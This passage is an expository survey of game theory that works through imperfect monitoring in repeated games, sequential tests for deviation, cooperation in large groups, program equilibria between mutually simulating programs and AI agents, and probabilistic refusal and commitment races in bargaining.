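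In Green and Porter's market, an extra unit of output lowers the price equally whichever firm produced it, so the firms cannot tell whom to penalise and can only punish everyone. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study a cartel in which each firm's sales are public but its prices are secret. Those firms can sustain collusion by having firms that sold too much pay firms that sold too little, but not by using punishments that treat all firms alike.

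### Testing a long record

Patient players can also reduce false alarms by collecting evidence over many rounds before they punish. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) work out how to do this when players have agreed to randomise. Players see each other's actions but not the probabilities used to choose them. They test whether the actions fit the agreement, and switch permanently to a one-shot equilibrium once the evidence against any player is strong enough.

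Suppose two players have agreed to choose left or right with equal probability. The test gives each player a score that starts at 1. After each action, it multiplies the player's score by the action's estimated probability and divides by the agreed probability. The estimate is (k + 1)/(t + 2) for an action that the player has taken k times in t earlier rounds. If she has chosen left 59 times in 98 rounds, the estimate for left is 60 per cent, so choosing left again multiplies her score by 1.2, and choosing right multiplies it by 0.8.

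For a player who uses equal probabilities, these factors average 1, so the score behaves like the wealth of a gambler in a fair game. A theorem proved by Jean Ville in 1939 implies that the probability of such a score ever reaching c is at most 1/c. With N players, punishing when a score reaches N/α therefore keeps the probability of ever having a false alarm to at most α. For two players and an α of 5 per cent, the threshold is 40. If the players instead repeated an ordinary test with a 5 per cent error rate every round, they would eventually punish even a compliant player.

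The test catches large deviations faster than small ones. A player who chooses left 60 per cent of the time reaches a score of 40 after roughly 300 rounds, and one who chooses left 55 per cent of the time after roughly 1,300. Let κ be the smallest deviation that the players want to be sure of catching, measured by its total variation distance from the agreed probabilities. Choosing left 60 per cent of the time is a deviation of 0.1. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a deviation smaller than κ gains at most κ, and false alarms cost a complier at most α. The strategy is therefore an ε-equilibrium with

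ε = κ + α.

If κ is 0.1 and α is 0.05, the error is 0.15, a quarter of the payoff if cooperation is worth 0.6.

The players also need enough patience for a late punishment to matter. Let ū be a player's highest possible payoff, v the agreed payoff and p the payoff under punishment. If the test takes at most τ rounds on average to catch a deviation of κ or more, the condition is

δ^τ ≥ (ū − (1 − α)v) / (ū − p).

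With ū = 1, v = 0.6, p = 0.3 and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.61. A τ of 300 then requires δ to be at least 0.9984, so the game has to last more than 600 rounds on average. If the players lower κ to 0.05, the error falls from 0.15 to 0.1, but τ rises to about 1,300 and the game has to last about 2,700 rounds. Capitaine and colleagues prove a less favourable bound for τ, with a term proportional to 1/κ⁵, so their theorem guarantees cooperation only for players much more patient than this example suggests.

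The guarantee covers only deviators who use the same probabilities in every round. Someone who complies for a long time builds up a clean record and can then deviate for a long time before the score changes noticeably. Capitaine and colleagues offer a second version that divides the game into blocks and tests each separately. At the end of a block, the players punish if anyone's frequencies differ too much from the agreed ones. This version covers every kind of deviation and is approximately subgame perfect, except after unlikely histories. A deviator can still gain a little by staying within the tolerance, or by taking the most profitable actions early in a block, when they count slightly more.

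The proof requires very long blocks. With two players, two actions each and an error of 0.1, the formula gives blocks of about 1.1 million rounds, and the game has to last between 180 and 360 million rounds on average. Far shorter blocks might also work, since a proof of this kind does not establish the minimum length.

If the agreement involves real randomisation and the game never ends, the second version is certain to punish someone falsely eventually. In the example, the probability of a false punishment is less than 3 in a billion per block, so this hardly affects expected payoffs, but it may still matter for fairness. Capitaine and colleagues compare their method to anti-doping programmes, which track an athlete's biological measurements and impose sanctions when natural variation becomes an unlikely explanation. An athlete may reasonably want a limit on the chance of ever being falsely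 accused, and only the first version provides one.

### Patience relative to detectability

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a general limit on what patience can achieve with poor information. In any Nash equilibrium, a player's average gain from a given way of deviating satisfies

gain ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance).

Detectability measures how much the deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. For a single alarm it equals (ρ − φ)²/(φ(1 − φ)). The payoff variance matters because players can be rewarded and punished only if their payoffs vary.

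To see how strong this limit is, suppose that each player in the prisoner's dilemma has a separate alarm, which goes off 10 per cent of the time if the player cooperates and 11 per cent if the player defects. Detectability is then 0.0011. Payoffs range from 0 to 5, so their variance is at most 6.25. If a player cooperates in a share x of rounds, switching to permanent defection gains at least x and changes the signals only in those rounds. The inequality then becomes

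x ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × 0.0011 × 6.25.

At δ = 0.9, a player can cooperate in at most 6 per cent of rounds, and at δ = 0.99 in at most 69 per cent. At δ = 0.999, the inequality no longer rules out full cooperation. Detectability depends on the square of ρ − φ, so halving a small difference between the two probabilities roughly quadruples how long the game must last.

The bound applies to the average over the whole game. Players can deter a deviation in one round by making the future depend heavily on that round's signal, but this leaves less of the future to deter deviations in other rounds. The bound holds whether signals are public or private, and even if a mediator collects them and advises the players. Conversely, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem for public signals that give separate information about each player. If 1 − δ is small enough relative to detectability, the players can sustain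 payoffs that are better for everyone than those of a one-shot equilibrium.

Reacting faster does not necessarily help. If firms set their output every day instead of every month, the per-period δ is closer to 1, but a day's prices contain less information than a month's. In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that two firms competing in quantities cannot collude, even with payments between them, if noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events, and the firms can respond to it quickly.

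### Large groups

Without noise, a one-bit public signal of whether everybody cooperated can be enough to deter defection in a group of any size, because a single defection always changes it. But if each member of a group of 1,000 defects by accident 1 per cent of the time, the other 999 all cooperate only about once in 23,000 rounds. A member's own choice affects the signal only in those rounds.

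In the latest version of their work on large groups, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, measure the available information by its channel capacity, C. This is the most that the signal can reveal about what the individual members did, and it is never more than the logarithm of the number of possible signals. They prove that if the ratio

(1 − δ)N/C

is large in a group of N players with independent noise, the players behave on average almost as they would in a single round. At a given δ, the amount of information therefore has to grow in proportion to the group. A market price or a pollution level doesn't provide this, but a website that rates every seller separately does. Because the result concerns the average member, it still allows a few members to have strong incentives. Buyers can keep one seller honest by monitoring that seller alone, however many buyers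 there are.

Random monitoring uses limited information almost as well as possible. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2023 version, a group of N members observes only M randomly chosen members in each round. They prove a folk theorem that applies if (1 − δ)N ln N / M is small enough. Doubling both the group and the number monitored, from 10 in 1,000 to 20 in 2,000, therefore raises the necessary length of the game by only about 10 per cent.

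Each time the group monitors a member, it adjusts that member's future payoff by an amount of order N/M times the gain from deviating. The group adds up these adjustments over a long block of rounds and settles them in the next block. For a compliant member, positive and negative adjustments nearly cancel out. Occasionally a member's total becomes so large that the group cannot reward or punish that member further, and everyone's behaviour has to change for the rest of the block. The factor ln N in the condition keeps this unlikely for all N members at once.

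Cooperation is far harder to sustain if the group can only punish everybody together. Suppose each member produces a good result 90 per cent of the time when complying, and a deviation turns one good result into a bad one and gains the deviator half of the range of possible payoffs in a round. The group punishes everyone if the number of good results falls below a threshold. A deviation therefore triggers the punishment only if the number would otherwise have been exactly at the threshold, which happens with probability ρ − φ, where φ is the probability of a false alarm. Since members cannot lose more than the whole range of payoffs per round to false alarms, φ/(ρ − φ) can be at most 2.

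In a large group, the number of good results varies so much by chance that only an extremely low threshold keeps φ/(ρ − φ) below 2. But the number almost never comes close to such a threshold, so the punishment has to be enormous. The normal approximation that Sugaya and Wolitzky use to explain their result gives these values:

| Members | Threshold, in standard deviations below the average | Punishment needed, as a multiple of the payoff range |
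|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 6 |
| 400 | 2.7 | about 280 |
| 1,600 | 5.8 | about 380 million |

The group can punish a member by taking away at most their payoffs from all future rounds, so the game must last, on average, at least as many rounds as the last column shows. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that this minimum length grows roughly exponentially with the size of the group, however accurately the group observes the results.

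David Hume reached a similar conclusion in the eighteenth century. He thought two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow, because each knows that if he fails to do his part, the other will abandon the project, but a thousand people could not. Large groups that do cooperate tend to punish the individuals who break the rules. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a cartel of more than 7,000 producers that accounts for over 90 per cent of Canadian production. It monitors its members' sales and can fine a producer who breaks the rules, impound the syrup and eventually seize the farm.

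## Programs that decide by simulating each other

A single-round game has no later rounds in which to punish a deviation, but players can still deter deviations by leaving the decision to computer programs that can read each other. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the text of the other programs as input and outputs that player's action in an ordinary game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

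Tennenholtz (2004) wrote *Program Equilibrium* with software agents in mind, such as programs that bid for their owners in online auctions. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suggest in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that program games could also model smart contracts, institutions with transparent rules, and AI agents that can see each other's source code.

A common example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each of two players either takes 1 for herself or gives 3 to the other. Giving counts as cooperating and taking as defecting:

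| | Column gives | Column takes |
|---|---|---|
| Row gives | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row takes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Taking always earns a player 1 more than giving, so the deviation gain is 1. The other player's decision to give is worth 3.

### Programs that compare their texts

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Against this program, a player who submits the same text gets 3, and one who submits anything else gets at most 1. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces the idea back to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

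With more players, the shared program also tells the others to hold any player whose program differs to the minimax payoff. Tennenholtz proves a folk theorem for this construction. Program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently, as long as nobody gets less than the minimax. For example, one player could give all the time and the other only 60 per cent of the time, for average payoffs of 1.8 and 3.4. The players don't need to be patient, because the punishment is immediate and certain.

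This equilibrium is brittle. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a 2026 interview by Filan, Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one program breaks it. It also breaks if one player writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" and the other writes the same rule the other way round. Both players wanted to cooperate, but their programs defect and each gets a payoff of 1. The false-alarm probability is therefore 1 for anyone who words the rule differently.

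A more robust program responds to what the opponent does instead of how its text looks. Some programs cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, even if their text differs slightly. But Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. It is usually easier to run the opponent's program and see what it does.

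### Cooperating at random and copying otherwise

If both players submit a program that runs the opponent's program and copies its action, every simulation starts another one and neither program ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability s, the stopping probability, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its action.

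When two of these copiers meet, each simulation starts another until one program happens to stop and cooperate. Every program above it in the chain copies that cooperation, so both players get a payoff of 3. If each program stops with probability s, the average number of simulations is (1 − s)/s, or 9 when s is 10 per cent.

Now suppose that the opponent submits some other program, which defects against the copier with probability x. This gains the opponent x on average. The copier simulates the opponent with probability 1 − s and then sees a defection with probability x. It therefore defects with probability (1 − s)x, which costs the opponent 3 each time. The opponent's expected payoff is

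3 + x − 3(1 − s)x,

which is no more than 3 if 3(1 − s) ≥ 1, or s ≤ 2/3.

An opponent who always defects gets 1.3 when s is 10 per cent, but she would get 3.7 if s were 90 per cent and would have no reason to cooperate.

A lottery with a punishing branch punishes only rarely, so its mixing rate q must be large enough to deter defection. The copier usually punishes defection, but with probability s it stops and acts unconditionally, so s must be small enough. Compliers also lose nothing, because two copiers cooperate whether they stop or simulate.

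The limit on s is lower in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, where a lone defector gets 5. An opponent who defects with probability x then expects

3 + 2x − 3(1 − s)x − (1 − s)x².

An opponent gains nothing by always defecting if s is at most 1/2. But when x is small, the last term hardly matters, so deterring occasional defections requires s to be at most 1/3. With s at 1/2, an opponent who defects half the time gets 3.125.

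### A repeated game inside a single round

Oesterheld compares the copier to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. A program that stops immediately is like a player in the first round, who has no previous move to copy. The program that simulates it is like a player in the second round, and so on.

The real decision falls in round t with probability s(1 − s)^(t−1). This is also the weight of round t in a discounted average with δ = 1 − s, so a small s corresponds to a patient player. The bounds on s also match those from the repeated game. Against tit for tat in the giving game, a single defection gains 1 and loses 3 in the next round, so deterrence requires 3δ ≥ 1, or s ≤ 2/3. With the earlier payoffs, the gain is 2 and the condition becomes s ≤ 1/3.

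Other strategies for two-player repeated games can be turned into programs in the same way if they react only to the opponent's last move. Oesterheld proves that the programs inherit properties of the original strategies. For example, against a player who always defects, tit for tat loses only in the first round. The copier loses to such a player only when it stops immediately, so it gets 1 − s on average instead of the 1 it would get by defecting.

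### Why the stopping probability should not be tiny

The incentives work for any s between 0 and 2/3, but the average running time grows roughly as 1/s. Filan thought it wasteful for two programs to call each other repeatedly when their final actions were already settled. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the work.

A long simulation can also cause defection. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that copies its opponent but defects if the simulation takes too long. Suppose the program has time to run the copier 20 times. It defects if none of those runs stops, which happens with probability (1 − s)²⁰.

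| s | Payoff from always defecting | Average simulations between two copiers | Chance that the time-limited program defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03 | 99 | 82% |
| 10% | 1.3 | 9 | 12% |
| 30% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0.08% |
| 60% | 2.8 | 0.7 | almost 0 |

But some opponents cooperate only if s is small. One of the proof-based programs cooperates only with programs that are likely enough to defect against a constant defector. The copier cooperates with a constant defector with probability s, so if the proof-based program requires a 95 per cent chance of defection, s can be at most 5 per cent. Oesterheld shows that the two programs cooperate if s meets this condition, and that the proof-based program defects if it doesn't.

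The simpler proof-based programs cooperate with the copier at any positive s. One kind looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. This is easy to prove about the copier, which either cooperates unconditionally or copies its opponent. Players who choose different methods can therefore cooperate, unlike players who write slightly different versions of Tennenholtz's program.

### Three players and a shared list of random numbers

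A program with two opponents can simulate both, but each program then starts 2(1 − s) simulations on average. If s is below 1/2, that average is more than one, and the simulations may never end. With s at 10 per cent, a program has only a 1 in 9 chance of finishing.

In some games, simulating one randomly chosen opponent is enough. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three players who can each either keep 2 or give 1 to everybody, including themselves. If one player defects with probability x, each of the others may simulate her directly or simulate somebody who is copying her, so both defect with probability x(1 − s)/(1 + s). The deviator gains x from her own defection and loses x(1 − s)/(1 + s) from each of the other two players', so she gains nothing overall by deviating if s is at most 1/3.

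This works because defecting punishes everyone, so the programs don't have to identify who defected first. In another game by Cooper and colleagues, they do have to identify the first defector. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to all three players, or defect and keep 8. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 from one of the other two and give it to the other. If player 1's program simulates only player 3 and finds a defection, it can't determine whether player 3 defected first or was punishing player 2, so it may fine the wrong player.

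The solution is to give every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that s is 10 per cent and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. The first number below 0.1 is the fourth, so each program treats its real decision as round 4. To work out the actions in round 1, it runs all the programs, including itself, on the list with the first three numbers removed. It removes two numbers for round 2 and one for round 3. It then chooses its action for round 4 based on the history of those three rounds.

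Each simulation starts closer to the number 0.04 in the list than the program running it does, so every simulation finishes. A program also can't determine how many numbers are missing from the start of its list, so it can't distinguish making the real decision from running in a simulation.

With this method, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players. If s is small enough, program equilibria can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than their minimax payoff, including payoffs that require a joint lottery. The expected payoffs equal the discounted averages in a repeated game with δ = 1 − s, so the trigger condition determines how small s has to be. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, programs that punish any past defection with permanent defection can use an s of up to 1/2, while the copier could use at most 1/3.

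Running time would be a serious problem if the programs repeated every calculation. With n players, a program in round T + 1 starts (n + 1)^T − 1 simulations, including those inside other simulations. That is 262,143 simulations for three players when T is 9, its average when s is 10 per cent. Most are duplicates, and a program that stores its results needs only 27. Cooper and colleagues prove that without storage the expected running time is infinite if at least two programs have s below 1/2. With storage it is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/s, as long as the programs choose their actions efficiently once they know the history.

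The players also have to agree on more than the copier requires. The match with a repeated game is exact only if they use the same source of random numbers and the same s. Oesterheld told Filan that programs with slightly different values of s would still finish, but their behaviour would be harder to analyse. The programs also have to punish any program that uses private random numbers, since these make behaviour harder to predict. This could penalise a program that uses them for an innocent purpose, such as choosing a password.

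If no public source of randomness is available, each player can put a random seed in her program, and the programs can combine the seeds into one list. No player can bias the list through her choice of seed. But a finite seed produces a finite list, so there is a last possible round. A program that could detect it was in that round could defect safely, because no other program could be simulating it. Cooper and colleagues hope that long seeds would make the last round too difficult to exploit, but they have not worked out the details.

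### Deviations that private randomness can hide

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to use its own, both for its decision and for its simulations of the others. Its simulations are consistent with one another but may not match what the other programs actually do.

This does no harm if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from everyone's actions, because only the average frequency of each action then matters. The game with players 2 and 3 is an example. Suppose player 2 defects with probability x, which gains her 5x. Each of the other two programs notices with probability at least x(1 − s). Player 3 responds by defecting, which costs player 2 3, and player 1 takes another 3 from her. Her expected gain is at most

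5x − 6x(1 − s),

which is zero or less if s is at most 1/6. Both punishments are necessary, because neither costs her as much as the 5 she gains.

Cooper and colleagues use three pirates with 30 gold pieces to show what goes wrong in other games. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the other two get nothing. If more than one defects, the first two in numerical order get 14 each. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If at least two do so, everyone gets 9 whatever the third pirate does, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

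With a shared list, the pirates can cooperate by agreeing that all three will hire lawyers after any deviation. A defector gains 4 once and loses 1 in every later round, so the trigger condition requires δ to be at least 4/5, or s to be at most 1/5.

Without a shared list, pirate 1 can submit a program that defects with probability x, based on a random number that comes after the stopping number. Another pirate's program removes only numbers from the start of its own list, so this later number is the same in all its simulations. Pirate 1 therefore defects in every simulated round or in none, and the probability of any simulated defection is at most x, however many rounds the program simulates. Whether pirate 1 defects in pirate 2's simulations is also independent of whether it defects in pirate 3's, and of what it really does.

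The table gives pirate 1's expected payoff if the other two detect defection with probability x and both respond in the same way:

| x | They respond with lawyers | They respond by defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.39 | 8.69 |
| 0.5 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 0.75 | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 |

Lawyers work only if both of the other pirates hire one. When x is 0.1, this happens at most 1 per cent of the time, while pirate 1 defects 10 per cent of the time. When defection is this rare, the others do better to respond by defecting, because a single defector leaves pirate 1 with nothing whenever pirate 1 cooperates. But their defection doesn't hurt pirate 1 when pirate 1 also defects, so it doesn't deter pirate 1 when x is large. When x is 0.75, pirate 1 gets more than 10 with either response, and Cooper and colleagues show that mixing the two does no better. Reducing s doesn't help, because the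 table already uses the highest possible probability of detection.

More simulations can help if they are independent. In a trust game, player 1 has 3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to 6. Player 2 can then keep all 6, or return 4 and keep 2. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulated player 2 returns 4. If player 2 is greedy with probability x, her expected payoff is (1 − x)(2 + 4x). This is 2.25 when x is 1/4 but only 2 when x is 0, so she prefers to be greedy some of the time.

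If player 1's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return the 4, player 2's expected payoff becomes (1 − x)²(2 + 4x). This is 1.69 when x is 1/4, and it is never more than the 2 she gets by being fair. Player 1's program can run any number of simulations because player 2's program is fair without running any. If both programs had to simulate each other, independent runs could again multiply without end.

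Even with this greater freedom, programs that rely only on simulation can't sustain the pirates' cooperation without shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues prove this for programs that always finish, whatever actions the others choose. The proof assigns each program a round according to how many layers of simulation it runs, and a program can detect only deviations from earlier rounds. Let t be the last round that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose that pirate 1 defects from round t onwards. Responding with defection doesn't deter this, since pirate 1 would still average at least 10.5. Responding with lawyers deters it only if pirate 2 reaches round t + 1 with probability at least 3/4, even if pirate 3 always detects the defection. Pirate 2 could then defect from round t + 1 onwards. To deter this, pirate 1 would have to reach round t + 2 with probability at least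 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t.

### Asking an oracle instead of running a simulation

Programs could avoid endless simulation if they had access to a reflective oracle. This is a hypothetical device that answers questions such as "does this program cooperate with probability greater than p?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. A program can query the oracle several times to estimate its own and its opponent's probability of cooperating to within a small error η.

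The oracle's reports must be accurate even though the programs act on them. If two programs each cooperate with the probability reported for the other, any shared probability is consistent, including zero. The oracle could report that both will defect, and both would. Such a self-consistent report is called a fixed point, and the programs must be designed so that bad fixed points, such as mutual defection, don't exist.

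One program does this by making small adjustments. It asks for both probabilities and checks whether both players would gain if each changed their behaviour slightly, for example by cooperating more. If so, it makes its own part of the change with probability a and otherwise acts as reported. Suppose the oracle reports that the program cooperates with probability p, but both players would gain by cooperating more. The program then actually cooperates with probability p + a(1 − p). The report is accurate enough only if

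a(1 − p) ≤ η, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − η/a.

If the oracle's error η is 0.01 per cent and the probability a of an adjustment is 1 per cent, the oracle can report only a p of 99 per cent or more. If a were no larger than η, even a report of mutual defection would be accurate enough for the oracle to give. So a must be much larger than η.

In the giving game, both players can gain from a joint change unless one of them already gives all the time. When two of these programs play each other, they therefore reach a nearly efficient, though possibly very unequal, outcome. Against an opponent that always defects, the program would keep adjusting until it cooperated almost all the time and got almost nothing.

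To prevent this, the program has a fallback: it defects if the reported probabilities would definitely give it less than its minimax payoff of 1. Against a constant defector, it then cooperates with a probability of at most order η. Two copies can't get stuck in the fallback, because if both defected, each would get exactly 1 and the fallback would no longer apply. At least one of them ends up cooperating nearly all the time, and the other at least about a third of the time.

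A greedier program might defect whenever its expected payoff was below 2. But if two such programs met, mutual defection would give each only 1, so a report that both defect would again be self-consistent. A program that requires this much from others can no longer cooperate with its own copy.

A simpler program replaces the copier's simulation with an oracle. It cooperates unconditionally with probability s, and otherwise cooperates with the probability that the oracle reports for its opponent. If two copies meet and the oracle makes no error, their probability of cooperating, p, must satisfy p = s + (1 − s)p, so p = 1. With an error of η, they cooperate with probability at least 1 − η(1 − s)/s. The stopping probability s must be much larger than η to rule out mutual defection, and at most 2/3 to deter defection in the giving game.

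### How strongly to respond

These programs must all decide how to treat an opponent who cooperates most of the time but not always. Oesterheld told Filan that game theory does not settle how much to punish somebody for defecting 5 per cent more. In the giving game, an opponent who defects 5 per cent of the time gains 0.05 and loses 3 each time the program defects in response, so defecting against her 1.7 per cent of the time would be enough to remove the gain. With s at 10 per cent, the copier defects 4.5 per cent of the time, which leaves her with 2.915. Tennenholtz's program would always defect against her, because any program that behaves differently also has a different text.

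The milder response looks better if the 5 per cent is an accident, but copying can also amplify accidents. Suppose two copiers have the same fault, which turns 5 per cent of their decisions to cooperate into defections. Each makes its own accidental defections and also copies the other's. With s at 10 per cent, they defect 34 per cent of the time, and each gets 2.31 instead of 3. With s at 50 per cent, they defect less than 10 per cent of the time, and each gets 2.81. A program that expects accidents from others therefore has another reason to keep s well above zero.

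The copier also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it 4 instead of 3. Oesterheld is not sure that this is a mistake, because the unconditional cooperator may be part of a test. For example, a player could choose at random from a series of programs in which program 0 always cooperates and each later program cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate with the program before it. Suppose the player submits program k with probability s(1 − s)^k. An opponent who would defect against program k gains 1 with that probability, but program k + 1 would then defect, so the opponent loses 3 with probability s(1 − s)^(k+1). The opponent doesn't gain by defecting if s is at most 2/3, the same bound as for the copier.

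Whether to exploit a program that always cooperates therefore depends on who probably wrote it. In a casual tournament, many programs are badly designed, and Oesterheld would try to exploit them. He would be more careful with a program written by someone who knows the research.

Oesterheld also has mixed feelings about the folk theorems. They show that programs can sustain cooperation, but also outcomes barely better for each player than the worst punishment the others could impose. The more equilibria there are, the harder it may be for players to settle on the same one. In practice, players would probably not see each other's full source code. A player might know the prompt an opponent gives to a language model but not the model's weights. Oesterheld thinks less information could reduce the number of equilibria, and mentions work in which programs see only how similar they are to each other.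 In some of those cases, only good equilibria remain.

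## Who carries out the punishment, and at what cost

A lottery or a program can carry out a punishment automatically, but a person usually has to decide after the deviation whether punishing is worth what they give up to do it. The ultimatum game is a simple example. A proposer offers to divide a sum of money with a responder, who can accept or refuse. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything.

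### Refusing with a small probability

A responder who cares only about money and decides after hearing the offer will accept any positive amount. A proposer who expects this keeps nearly everything. Suppose instead that the responder considers an equal split fair and refuses any offer below 50 out of a sum of 100. A proposer who knows this offers 50. If the proposer offers 40 anyway, refusing costs the responder 40.

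The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a cheaper policy, which is to refuse just often enough that the proposer gains nothing by being unfair. Let f be the proposer's fair share in the responder's eyes, and k the amount the proposer tries to keep. An unfair proposer gains k − f if the responder accepts, and loses f if she refuses. If q is the probability of refusal, the general inequality becomes

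(1 − q)(k − f) ≤ qf, or equivalently 1 − q ≤ f/k.

The responder can accept an unfair offer with probability f/k, where f is the fair share and k is what the proposer keeps. The proposer then earns f on average, however much they demand. If the responder accepts unfair offers slightly less often than this, an unfair proposer earns less on average than a fair one.

When the proposer keeps 60 and offers 40, the responder accepts with probability 50/60 and refuses with probability 1/6, or about 16.7 per cent. The proposer then averages 50 and the responder about 33. If the responder refuses 17 per cent of the time instead, the proposer's average falls to 49.8.

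| Proposer keeps | Chance of refusal | Responder's average | Average amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 9.1% | 40.9 | 9.1 |
| 60 | 16.7% | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 75 | 33.3% | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 90 | 44.4% | 5.6 | 44.4 |

These probabilities are not very small, because a proposer who is refused loses only the 50 that a fair offer would have earned. Laboratory subjects refuse even more often. In one experiment on dividing $10, they accepted 79 per cent of offers of $4 and 45 per cent of offers of $3, so a proposer who tried to keep $7 averaged $3.15.

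The formula also assumes that a refusal is final. If the proposer can come back with an equal split, the proposer gains by demanding 90 first. The responder accepts that 56 per cent of the time and the proposer settles for 50 otherwise, so the proposer averages 72 and the responder 28. To prevent this, the responder has to turn down the equal split as well, although it is fair.

### Honest disagreements about fairness

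The policy treats a sincere proposer the same as a greedy one. If the proposer believes that a fair share is 60 out of 100 and the responder believes it is 50, they lose the whole sum one time in six. If each feels entitled to 60, the responder thinks the proposer deserves only 40 and refuses a third of the time. Small disagreements rarely lead to refusal, though. A proposer who keeps 51 is refused 2 per cent of the time, whereas a responder who always refused unfair offers would lose everything over a difference of 1.

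Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, had earlier stated the principle behind the policy, which is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under a fair one. Suppose Anna and Ben play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation gives each of them 12 in total and constant defection gives each of them 8. Anna thinks 12 each is fair, but Ben thinks the fair result is 11 for her and 13 for him. If Anna accepted Ben's split, other people would have a reason to adopt his idea of fairness. She can safely accept 10 for herself and 11 for Ben, because he then gets less than the 12 he would have had under her split.

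In the discussion of that post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each player gets what the other considers that player's fair share. Anna would get 11 and Ben 12. In the ultimatum game, the proposer would get 50 and the responder 40, so they would waste 10 instead of 16.7. But a player's payoff would no longer depend on that player's own claim, so Ben could lower Anna's share without lowering his own, out of spite or as a threat. A small penalty for each additional unit of unfairness would make Ben lose by doing this instead of leaving him indifferent, just as rounding q up does for a deviator.

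### Whether the policy deters threats

Yudkowsky argues that probabilistic refusal also removes the advantage of committing first. A proposer who has irrevocably committed to keeping 60 still receives no more than 50 on average.

When a clash is very bad for both sides, a tiny probability of punishment is enough to deter deviation. *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of two drivers at an intersection. A driver who crosses alone gets 1, a driver who stays gets 0, and both get −100 if they both cross. With a traffic light that favours each of them half the time, they average 0.5. Compared with that average, a driver who commits to crossing every time gains 0.5 if the other stays and loses 100.5 if they crash. The other driver can remove the gain by crossing anyway with probability 0.5/101, or about 0.5 per cent. This lowers her average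 payoff by about 0.5 compared with always staying.

Critics object that a policy of sometimes refusing threats works only on people who take it into account before they make a threat. A threatener can also adopt a fixed policy, for the same reason as the target, which is to make the other side adapt. If both do this in advance, the threatener makes the threat anyway and the target sometimes refuses, which leaves both worse off.

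Whether threats made without regard to the target's policy are profitable depends on how many targets give in. Suppose that a share p of responders accept any offer and the rest use the formula. A proposer who demands 60 then averages 60p + 50(1 − p), which is more than 50 for any positive p. The other responders can cancel this gain by refusing more often. If p is 10 per cent, they have to refuse 18.5 per cent of the time instead of 16.7. If p is above 5/6, a demand for 60 is profitable even if all the others always refuse it. The same is true of a demand for 90 if p is above 5/9.

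Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries that advanced AI systems could rush to make commitments before they know much about one another, because whoever commits first can make the others adapt. Two systems might each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but calculate fair shares slightly differently. When they met, their commitments would force them into a war that neither wanted.

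If both had adopted probabilistic refusal, their small disagreement would have done them little harm. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) reaches a similar position. Its author first argued that a superintelligent AI (ASI) could escape the race by not simulating its opponent until it had committed itself. The author then found a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, and now claims only that the proposed solution keeps a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

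Defenders of the policy add that potential targets have a common interest in resisting threats, and that a threatener has to risk a damaging clash for an uncertain gain. Critics accept that these asymmetries exist but doubt that they are strong enough. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that he cannot derive the policy from first principles. The arithmetic proves that a threatener who expects the policy has nothing to gain, but it can't prove that threateners will expect it. When they don't, following the policy does the target serious harm.

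### When a threat is believed

The responder's policy looks like an empty threat, which is a threat that a player would not carry out if tested. When her lottery tells her to refuse 40, she could still accept and be 40 better off. If the proposer expects her to do that, the policy deters nothing. A private lottery makes it harder to convince the proposer that she will refuse, since nobody else can check how often she intended to.

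A mechanism avoids this difficulty if the planner is bound by the draw, though the planner may well regret the result. A town that draws the punishing branch must carry it out, although nearly everyone would prefer another draw. If residents expect the town to draw again, the branch no longer deters lies.

In a repeated game, the players can make punishment worthwhile for those who carry it out, for example by rewarding them later. This works without an outside authority, but only if the players expect to keep interacting for a long time and have good information about who punished whom.

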